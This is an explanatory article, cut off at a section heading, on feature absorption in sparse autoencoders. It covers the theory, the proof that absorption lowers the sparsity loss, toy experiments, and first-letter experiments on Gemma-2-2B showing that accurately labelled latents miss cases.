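# Feature absorption: why accurate-looking labels for sparse-autoencoder latents miss cases

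## Sparse autoencoders and the labels given to their latents

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into units small enough to inspect one at a time. Researchers call these units latents and usually give each one a short label, such as "words starting with S". When absorption occurs, a latent does not activate on some of the words its label covers, because a more specific latent, such as one for the word "short", activates in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the fault and warned that it may make latents unreliable as classifiers, a serious problem for anyone who monitors them for signs of bias or deception.

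### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector comes to include information about the surrounding text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its values at a chosen layer are the token's activations.

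In large language models, individual numbers in the vector rarely seem to stand for one concept, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Concepts seem to correspond better to directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which represent each word by one vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

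The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. SAE research usually assumes the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write down, in which an activation vector x is a weighted sum of directions:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each dᵢ is the direction of one concept, the weight fᵢ (zero or positive) is how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant offset. Most of the weights are zero on any given token, since most concepts are unrelated to it. The hypothesis may have exceptions. For example, days of the week and months of the year appear to lie on circles within two-dimensional planes, although Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that this interpretation of the circles is still disputed.

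A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more than n concepts. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the model uses directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, they interfere with one another, so a measurement of one concept's strength also picks up a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

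In an example from Shi and colleagues, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent three concepts. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, measuring the vector along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strength for each concept, so two dimensions have carried three concepts. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, however, their vectors cancel out and the result is the same as if none were present, so the scheme works only when few concepts occur together.

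Training can produce such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread them out as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of what they found in these toy networks carries over to real ones.

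### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a very large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock from the activations alone. An SAE is an attempt to do so. It consists of two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

The input x is an activation vector with n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix E, adds the offset a, and applies ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero. The result z has m numbers, one for each latent, and m is much larger than n. A latent is active on a token, or fires, when its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies z by the matrix D and adds the offset c to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x.

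Each latent has two directions. Its row in E is the encoder direction, which, together with the offset, determines when the latent fires. Its column in D is the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The latents and their directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Developers often align each latent's two directions at the start of training, but nothing keeps them aligned afterwards. Training can therefore make what a latent detects differ from what it adds to the reconstruction, and absorption depends on this possibility.

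Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values (‖z‖₁) multiplied by a constant λ. An SAE trained with a larger λ uses fewer latents per token and reconstructs the vector less accurately.

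The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither term refers to concepts. Researchers hope that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few parts will consist of meaningful parts, and often it does. But in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own latent, and it would have no structure worth studying.

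The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The penalty in the loss above sums the latents' values instead of counting the active latents, because a count changes in whole steps and so gives training no useful gradient. As a side effect, the penalty pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that ought to be strong, because reducing any value reduces the sum.

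Gao and colleagues avoid this with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. They train on reconstruction error alone, and the developer sets L0 directly by choosing k. With k = 2 and candidate values of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.9, only the first and third latents fire. Whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values as well as its own, so a latent that would have been active under ReLU can be set to zero because k others have larger values.

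Two variants are common in the literature on absorption. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies TopK selection to a whole batch of tokens at once, which fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets individual tokens use more or fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training and sets any value below it to zero. It can penalise L0 directly, using approximate gradients.

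The best-known public collections use JumpReLU. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has a similar range of dictionary sizes and target L0 values from 10 to 150. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 100, about 0.6% of the latents are active on an average token.

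SAEs never reconstruct activations completely. The SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on a small model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* left 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

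### Features and latents

Early papers on SAEs used the word "feature" both for concepts inside the language model and for units of the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues used separate terms for the two, and much later work has followed them. In this usage, a feature is a concept that the language model represents, such as "this token starts with S", and a latent is a unit of an SAE, which may or may not match a feature. Shi and colleagues explain that the terms should stay separate because the method is supposed to establish whether latents correspond to the model's features, and using one word for both would assume that they do.

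"Feature" remains harder to define than "latent". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. A latent can be inspected directly, by looking at its two directions and the record of when it fires.

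Labels often match their latents imperfectly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one to see whether the first SAE's latents could be split into smaller components. Many could, including a latent for "Einstein", which split into components such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The label "Einstein" may accurately describe when that latent fires without indicating that the latent also adds a "scientist" component to the reconstruction.

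### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered but unnamed latents, and a dictionary of 16,000 is too large for people to name by hand. The standard procedure is to run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, and collect the passages on which a given latent fires most strongly, sometimes with a selection of weaker ones. A second language model reads these passages and proposes a short description of what they share, which becomes the label. The label is then scored, by methods that differ in their details. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives the label and a mixture of passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Another way to make labels takes less computation because it doesn't use a second language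 model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels 99% of an SAE's 131,072 latents with the five tokens that activated each most strongly. The other 1% never fired on the training text and have no label.

Both kinds of label start from examples where the latent fired. These examples help identify what the latent responds to, but they are poor evidence of which cases it misses.

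### Precision, recall and linear probes

Precision and recall are standard measures that separate these questions. Precision is the share of tokens activating the latent that fit the label. Recall is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the latent. If a text contains 1,000 tokens starting with S, and a latent labelled "starts with S" fires on 950 of them and on nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 95%.

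| | Token starts with S | Token does not start with S |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 950 | 0 |
| Latent stays silent | 50 | all the others |

Precision is 950 out of 950, or 100%, and recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.97 here.

The label is correct for all 950 tokens on which the latent fires, so a person who read every one of them would find no mistake. But it does not show that the latent misses 50 other tokens that fit the label, or whether those 50 are scattered at random or are all instances of the same few words.

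Some of the original papers use precision and recall the other way round. Gao and colleagues, for instance, treat the label as a prediction of when the latent will fire, so an overly broad label has good recall and poor precision. Under the definitions above, the latent would have good precision and poor recall.

Measuring a latent's recall requires a list of all the tokens that fit its label, compiled independently of the latent. For first-letter labels, researchers can compile the list from the tokens' spelling. To check whether the language model's own activations contain the first-letter information for a given token, they use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations for which the right answers are known. The probe learns one weight for each number in the activation vector and uses the weighted sum to classify whether the token starts with, for example, S.

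A probe's weights also form a direction, which researchers can compare with the latents' encoder and decoder directions. If the probe finds "starts with S" in a token's activations but the latent with that label does not activate, the information was present in the activations.

Probes have their own limits as a reference. Shi and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. The model may not use that property; many properties of the input can be read this way even from networks with random, untrained weights. A probe can also perform poorly on a feature that is present. For example, two rare features can share a single dimension, with one raising the value and the other lowering it. A decoder with a ReLU then recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each. Disagreement between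 a probe and a latent is therefore most informative when the probe is accurate on tokens it has not seen and an intervention on the activations confirms that the model uses the property.

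## What absorption is and why training for sparsity produces it

Every token that spells "short" starts with S, but so do other tokens, such as "snake" and "seven". Chanin and colleagues describe such a pair of features as a hierarchy, in which "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child.

An SAE with one latent for each of these features could represent "short" by firing both. One latent would add the parent's direction to the reconstruction, the other would add the child's, and both labels would hold on every token. Absorption is another way of dividing the work between the same two latents:

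| | Encoder (when the latent fires) | Decoder (what it adds) |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent, labelled "starts with S" | The token starts with S and is not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbing latent, labelled "short" | The token is "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

The main latent still fires on "snake" but not on "short", where the absorbing latent adds both directions by itself. Both reconstructions are the same as before, but "short" now uses one active latent instead of two.

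The main latent's decoder is still exactly the parent's direction, but its encoder has changed to exclude the child. The absorbing latent's encoder still detects only the child, but its decoder now also includes the parent's direction.

In this ideal case, both latents have perfect precision. The absorbing latent also has perfect recall, although the label "short" leaves out half of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The main latent has lower recall because it misses every instance of one child, or of several children if several latents have absorbed the parent.

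In partial absorption, the main latent fires only weakly on the child's tokens because the absorbing latent supplies most of the parent's direction there.

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, in which a "maths" latent in a small dictionary is replaced by separate "algebra" and "geometry" latents in a larger one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". If another latent fires on labradors in place of the "dog" latent, the "dog" latent becomes a latent for all other dogs. Its strongest examples are still dogs of many kinds, so it still gets the label "dog". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction.

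### The proof

Chanin and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that absorption lowers the loss. Let P be the parent feature's direction and C the child's. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, so P·P = 1, C·C = 1 and P·C = 0. Every feature that is present has strength 1, and the SAE has no offsets. The activation vector is then P when only the parent is present and P + C when the child is present too. It never contains C without P, because the two features form a hierarchy.

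The proof compares a range of possible SAEs that differ in one number, d, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | P − dC | P |
| Child's latent | C | C + dP |

At d = 0, each latent detects and adds its own feature. As d grows, the main latent's encoder subtracts more of the child feature, and the child's latent adds more of the parent feature.

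The reconstruction has to be checked for both kinds of input. When only the parent is present, the latents' values are:

main latent: ReLU((P − dC)·P) = 1

child's latent: ReLU(C·P) = 0

The reconstruction is 1 × P, which is correct. When the child is present as well, the values are:

main latent: ReLU((P − dC)·(P + C)) = 1 − d

child's latent: ReLU(C·(P + C)) = 1

The reconstruction is (1 − d)P + (C + dP). The terms in d cancel, leaving P + C, which is again correct. If neither feature is present, both latents are inactive and add nothing. The reconstruction error is zero for every value of d, so only the sparsity penalty can make one value better than another.

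That penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' values. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens that contain both parent and child, and p₁₀ the share that contain the parent alone. The sum is (1 − d) + 1 = 2 − d on the first group and 1 on the second, so the average over all tokens is:

sparsity cost = p₁₁(2 − d) + p₁₀

Increasing d lowers the sparsity penalty in proportion to p₁₁. So if the child ever occurs and the penalty has any weight, the loss within this range of SAEs is lowest at d = 1.

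In the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. Full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25. The main latent then fires on 20% of inputs, although the parent is present on 25%, so the latent's recall falls from 100% to 80%.

Counting active latents gives the same two figures, 0.30 and 0.25, but the count stays at 0.30 until d reaches 1. The sum of the values falls steadily as d increases, so training by small steps can reduce it all the way to 0.25.

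### Why a hierarchy makes the difference

Replacing two active latents with one would reduce the sparsity penalty for any two features that sometimes occur together, even if neither is the parent of the other. Dorrell points out that whenever two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing in that input's direction could reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. Usually, though, the SAE has too few latents to do this. Two independent features, A and B, produce three kinds of input (A alone, B alone, and both), so giving each kind its own latent takes three latents. An SAE with only two has to activate both when A and B occur together.

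A child feature never appears without its parent, so the pair produces only two kinds of input, the parent alone and both together. Two latents can represent one kind each, which reduces the number of active latents without requiring a larger dictionary.

If the missing third kind were included, so that the child sometimes appeared alone, an SAE with full absorption would fire the child's latent in those cases and reconstruct P + C instead of C. More generally, the reconstruction would contain an unwanted dP, which is a squared error of d². Absorption would then reduce accuracy as well as improve sparsity, and the best value of d would depend on how often the child appeared alone and how heavily the loss weighted the sparsity penalty.

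### Two premises of the proof

The proof leaves a loophole because it lets decoder vectors vary in length. The decoder vector of the child's latent is C + dP, whose length grows from 1 at d = 0 to √2 at d = 1. A longer decoder vector makes the same contribution with a smaller latent value, and the penalty applies only to latent values. If nothing limited their length, training could lower the penalty without changing the dictionary's directions, by making every decoder vector longer and every latent value smaller. Many developers therefore hold decoder vectors at length 1. Others multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector in the penalty, and Dorrell shows that the two remedies have the same solutions up to scale.

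Part of the saving in the proof could therefore come from the longer vector. Repeating the calculation with decoder vectors of length 1 removes that part. At full absorption, the absorbing latent's decoder direction becomes (P + C)/√2, and it needs a value of √2 to reconstruct P + C. The cost is then:

0.05 × √2 + 0.20 ≈ 0.271

This is above the 0.25 in the original proof but below the 0.30 for an SAE without absorption. For other values of d, the absorbing latent's value is √(1 + d²), and the sparsity penalty is p₁₁(1 − d + √(1 + d²)) + p₁₀.

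| d | Main latent's value when the child is present | Cost in the proof | Cost with decoder vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The sparsity penalty still falls at every step, so the argument still holds, but the reduction is a little under 60% of the original. The penalty falls because the diagonal of a unit square, about 1.41, is shorter than two of its sides, which total 2.

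The other premise, that the SAE has weights of this form, is harder to remove. Chanin and colleagues state their conclusion under this assumption. The proof compares SAEs that differ only in d, so it doesn't rule out a quite different set of weights with an even lower loss.

A stronger result covers the case of two features, a parent and a child. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians to determine when the best dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges features that occur together. The general problem is open, but Levine settles the two-feature case in the research agenda behind it, according to Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The best possible dictionary has one direction on the parent and one on the sum of parent and child, scaled to length 1, which are the decoder directions of full absorption.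 The result assumes that each input gets the best possible latent values, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with its encoder in one step.

Dorrell makes the same assumption about the encoder but allows for any number of features and any kind of data. His result is a condition that the latents must satisfy at every local optimum, meaning any dictionary that no small change can improve. For two latents, A and B, it can be checked as follows:

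1. Rescale B's values so that their average over all tokens is 0 and their lowest value is −1.
2. Take only the tokens on which A is silent, and note the range of B's rescaled values there.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions. Minus this cosine must lie within the range.

The same must hold with A and B exchanged.

Suppose that A fires on every dog and B on every labrador. When A does not fire, there are no dogs and therefore no labradors, so B's rescaled value is always −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, so the two decoder directions must be identical. At any other angle, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. A dictionary with separate, accurate latents for dogs and labradors is therefore never optimal, however distinct the two features are in the language model.

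Absorption makes the pair stable. A is now silent on labradors as well as on everything that isn't a dog, so B takes both low and high values while A is silent. In the toy example, B fires on 5% of inputs and its rescaled value when active is (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19, so its range while A is silent is −1 to 19. A fires on 20% of inputs, and its range while B is silent is −1 to 4. Both ranges cover −1 to 1, where the negative of a cosine always lies, so the condition holds at any angle.

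Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. He checked about 14 million pairs, formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents. On the kind of text used to train the SAE, he found no violations, meaning no pair with distinct directions in which one latent fired only when the other did. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent rarely fires on English text, and when it does, it fires on French loan words. On French Wikipedia, it was active across much of the text, including every time a latent for words such as "as" or "like" fired.

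This agrees with the theory, but it isn't direct evidence of absorption, since latents for unrelated features would also pass the test. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it rules out the dictionary people would want without showing which of the permitted dictionaries training will produce.

### Toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested what training produces by using synthetic data with known features. They placed four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%, always with strength 1. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations.

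When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. In a second run, the researchers let the second feature occur only with the first, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for the first feature kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when the second feature was present. The latent for the second feature now added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two features, which were still independent, each kept an accurate latent.

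Only the pattern of co-occurrence differed between the two runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption. The dictionary had a latent for every feature, and all the directions were at right angles, so neither a shortage of latents nor interference between overlapping directions can explain it.

Features in a language model are unlikely to be as uniform as this. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the strength of the parent vary, with a variance of 0.1, and kept the child's at 1. The result was partial absorption:

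| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

An absorbing latent adds the parent and child features in a fixed proportion, so it can't adjust when the strength of one changes relative to the other. Chanin and colleagues explain the main latent's weak activity as a correction for the resulting error.

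The numbers fit this explanation closely. If the absorbing latent's decoder vector has length 1, a value of 1.27 that supplies 1.00 of the child also supplies √(1.27² − 1²) ≈ 0.78 of the parent. The main latent then has to add 0.22 to bring the parent up to 1.00, or 0.12 to bring it up to 0.90. These match the values in the table. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the absorbing latent already supplies slightly too much. Correcting this would require a negative value from the main latent, which the ReLU prevents, so the main latent outputs zero.

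The main latent can therefore fire on one child token and not another, depending on how strongly the parent is present, and a label such as "starts with S" doesn't reflect this. The boundary between partial and full absorption also depends on the type of SAE. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold above 0.22 would not fire on any of the three inputs that contain the child.

Chanin and colleagues then relaxed the hierarchy so that the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The main latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when only the parent was. The absorbing latent fired at 1.05 when the child occurred with the parent and at 0.95 when the child occurred alone. Absorption was weaker than before but still clearly visible. This matters for language models, where few concepts are likely to form perfect hierarchies.

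The trade-off between accuracy and sparsity doesn't easily explain this last result. By the same calculation as before, the absorbing latent contributes about 0.32 of the parent whenever it fires with a value of 1.05. When the child appears alone, as it does in 5% of its occurrences, this unwanted contribution leaves a squared error of about 0.09, or 0.0046 averaged over all the child's occurrences. In the other 95%, absorption reduces the sum of the latents' values from 2 to 1.72. Chanin and colleagues give the sparsity penalty a weight of 0.00003, so this reduction lowers the average loss by only about 0.000008. If the training software weighted the two terms as the proof does, then an SAE without absorption would have had a lower loss and training did not reach the optimum.

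### Absorption without a penalty on values

The proof depends on a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which TopK SAEs don't have. They instead limit the number of active latents, which favors absorption because using one latent for both parent and child leaves another free for a different feature. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE and twelve features at right angles to each other. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features each occurred independently on 15% of inputs. The trained SAE clearly showed absorption between the latents for the parent and child.

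The paper's text gives the average number of active latents, k, as 2, but a figure caption gives it as 12. The smaller number is more plausible because, if the SAE had one latent per feature, as in the other toy experiments, k = 12 would let every latent fire on every input, and there would be no pressure towards sparsity.

An average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features. Firing one latent for each would exceed the limit of k = 2, so the SAE would have to leave some features out of the reconstruction. Full absorption saves one latent each time the child occurs, which lowers the average number needed to 2.14 − 0.24 = 1.90, within the limit. Absorbing the parent therefore makes the reconstruction more accurate, even though the SAE's loss contains no sparsity penalty.

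The choice of k may have mattered a good deal, since k lies between the two figures. With k = 3, for example, the SAE could have represented every feature separately without exceeding the average, and the experiment doesn't show whether absorption would still have occurred.

### An experiment with neither recovery nor merging

All of these toy models are small, and their features don't overlap. Plascencia tried a harder case in September 2026, following a protocol from Levine's research agenda. The data had 256 features in only 64 dimensions, with directions drawn at random, so the directions had to overlap, as they presumably do in a language model.

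Plascencia grouped the features into 128 possible parent-child pairs and varied the share of pairs that formed a hierarchy from none to all. An ordinary feature occurred on one input in 32. A child in a hierarchy could occur only with its parent, which reduced its rate to one in 1,024. Each feature's strength varied between 1 and 2. The SAEs were plain, with a ReLU encoder, a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, and decoder vectors of length 1. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different random starting points for each of ten combinations of settings, 200 in all.

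He defined the possible outcomes in advance. An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if every true feature had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the latent's decoder direction and the feature's direction. A latent counted as merging two features if its decoder direction was very close to a weighted sum of their directions but had a cosine of at most 0.90 with each. Full absorption would normally count as a merge, because when two features are at right angles, the absorbing latent's cosine with each is about 0.71. The weak absorption in the 95% experiment would not count as a merge, because that latent's cosine with the child was about 0.95.

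None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a hierarchy. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the best-matching latent for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. In every combination of settings, an average of at most 3.6% of features had their own latent with a similarity above 0.95. The SAEs also activated far too many latents at once. When all pairs were hierarchical, an average input contained 1.6% of the features but activated 45% of the latents. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase, in which many poorly aligned latents together reconstruct the data.

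Longer training made almost no difference. In the settings with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates moved the typical best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol computed each update from the whole dataset, so Plascencia repeated the experiment with the small random batches that SAE developers normally use. Training was about 64 times faster this way, which let him cover all 165 combinations in the protocol with another 3,300 SAEs. Again there were no recoveries and no merges, although a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features. The number of latents had more effect than the hierarchies. In one comparison, doubling it from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with their own latent from 0.1% to 3.6%.

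Plascencia suggests several reasons why his results differ from those of the toy studies. His data are more crowded, with about eight features present at once when there are no hierarchies, compared with an average of 0.4 in Chanin and colleagues' four-feature experiment. He also trained his SAEs without common additions, such as methods for reviving latents that have stopped firing. Finally, his definitions set strict numerical thresholds, whereas the toy studies identified absorption by its overall pattern in the encoder and decoder. The thresholds can explain only part of the difference, because most of his latents were nowhere near them.

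He also cautions that the absence of merges may not contradict the theory, because Levine's proof concerns two features and the best possible latent values, while the experiment used 256 features and values computed by an encoder. The trained SAEs may have missed the optimum, or the optimum for this harder problem may look different. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because making a feature a child also made it 32 times rarer. All the SAEs were trained on data from the same random set of 256 directions, so another set could give different results.

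The experiment shows that a proof about the best dictionary need not hold for every trained one. In this setting, the latents hardly matched features at all, so there were few parent latents for a child to take over from. Plascencia makes a similar point about remedies for absorption, such as nested dictionaries, which depend on latents that roughly line up with features.

Published SAEs for language models typically activate well under 1% of their latents on a token, and many of those latents follow a recognisable concept closely enough for researchers to label them. Under these conditions, absorption can make a label miss cases, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

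## First-letter experiments on language models

For most concepts, people can't easily list the cases in which a latent should fire. If a latent labelled "deception" doesn't fire on an ambiguous passage, people can disagree about whether it missed anything. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling to avoid this problem, since anyone can check the first letter of every token in the vocabulary.

Spelling also provides thousands of parent-child pairs with no exceptions, since every S word is a child of "starts with S". The model has to learn which letter a word starts with, because it receives "short" as one numbered token rather than five letters. It can name the first letter only if its activations carry information about the spelling.

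The first version of the paper appeared in September 2024 and covered only Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The version Chanin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, adds the proof, the toy models and two more language models. The main figures for Gemma are the same in both.

### The task

Each line of the prompt follows the template "{token} has the first letter: {letter}". The first few lines are complete, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M". The last line has a new token and no answer, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The tokens contain only English letters, sometimes with a space in front, because many tokens include the space before a word.

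With ten random examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B identified first letters with high accuracy for tokens of every length, although it became worse at spelling out whole tokens as they got longer. When a latent fails to fire on a word, the model can therefore usually still identify the word's first letter.

Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the token in question ("dog" in the example), not at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and tested the probes and the latents on the other 20%. They used the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of the model and a wide range of L0 values.

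### Latents compared with probes

For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly. Picking the single latent that best predicts the letter gave nearly identical results, so the choice of method can't explain much of the later findings.

F1 scores for the latents varied widely between SAEs, but in every SAE the average was below that of the probes. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained for exactly this task and SAEs are trained without first-letter labels. It still shows that the activations contained first-letter information that the best single latent did not capture.

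The kind of error depended on L0. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall. When they fired, the token nearly always started with the right letter, but they missed many tokens that did. In SAEs with a high L0, the latents had high recall and low precision, firing on most of the right tokens but also on many wrong ones.

Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the best settings, because the best L0 varies by letter. Latents for rare letters such as Z scored highest at the lowest L0, and those for some other letters at around 30 to 50.

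Labels are more misleading at low L0, because almost all the examples that activate a latent fit its label.

### The word "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. On a sample prompt with a series of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". The probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it, so the first-letter information was present in the activations.

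Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" with a leading space and "SHORT", and these examples don't suggest any special connection with the letter S.

Its decoder direction does, however. The cosine similarity between this direction and the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, which must therefore be about 0.6. Latent 1085 makes up for the small overlap by firing about five times as strongly. (The paper describes this as a comparison on "short" itself, but the main latent's value there is zero, so it presumably refers to the main latent's value on other S words.)

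If decoder vectors have length 1, a latent's contribution along the probe's direction is its value multiplied by its cosine similarity with the probe. Taking the main latent's usual value as 1, the two contributions are:

main latent on an ordinary S word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the reconstructions of other S words. The toy models showed the same pattern, but in the simplest case the absorbing latent had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent. Here the similarity is only 0.12, so the parent's direction makes up 1.4% of the decoder vector's squared length (0.12² ≈ 0.014). The rest presumably represents the meaning and usage of "short". An overlap this small would be easy to dismiss as interference between unrelated directions.

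To test whether a latent affects the language model's answer, Chanin and colleagues used ablation, which means removing one component and measuring how the output changes. They first replaced the activation vector x with the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, which together equal x exactly. They then set a latent with value a and decoder direction d to zero, which changes the vector from x to x − ad, and ran the rest of the model on the result. This removes only that latent's contribution, so any change in the answer comes from removing it.

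They measured the effect on this quantity:

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the 25 wrong letters)

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the correct letter against a typical wrong one by about 2.7.

On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, which means it divided those odds by about 400. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Chanin and colleagues conclude that latent 1085 is responsible for the model identifying S as the first letter of "short". The latent is part of the SAE rather than the language model, so the experiment removes the part of the model's activations that the SAE assigns to that latent.

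This result alone has another possible explanation. Removing most of what the activations contain about the word "short" might leave the model unable to tell which word it was reading, and it would then lose the first letter along with everything else. So the researchers repeated the ablation after projecting the probe's direction out of the latent's decoder direction. This splits the decoder direction into two parts:

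d = 0.12p + r

Here p is the unit vector in the probe's direction, and r is the part perpendicular to it. The second ablation removed only the r part and left the p part. The large effect disappeared, and latent 1085 no longer stood out from the others. The model could still name the letter after losing nearly everything the latent contributed, as long as it kept the small component along the S direction.

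Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name the wrong first letter. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often replaced the first letter in the model's answer with the new one. The edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. These results are averages, and the effect varied widely between tokens, with some edits succeeding completely and others having no effect.

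Absorption would produce such failures, because setting an already inactive latent to zero changes nothing, and the absorbing latent would still supply the original letter. Chanin and colleagues do not report whether the tokens where editing failed were the absorbed ones, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Finding the main latents

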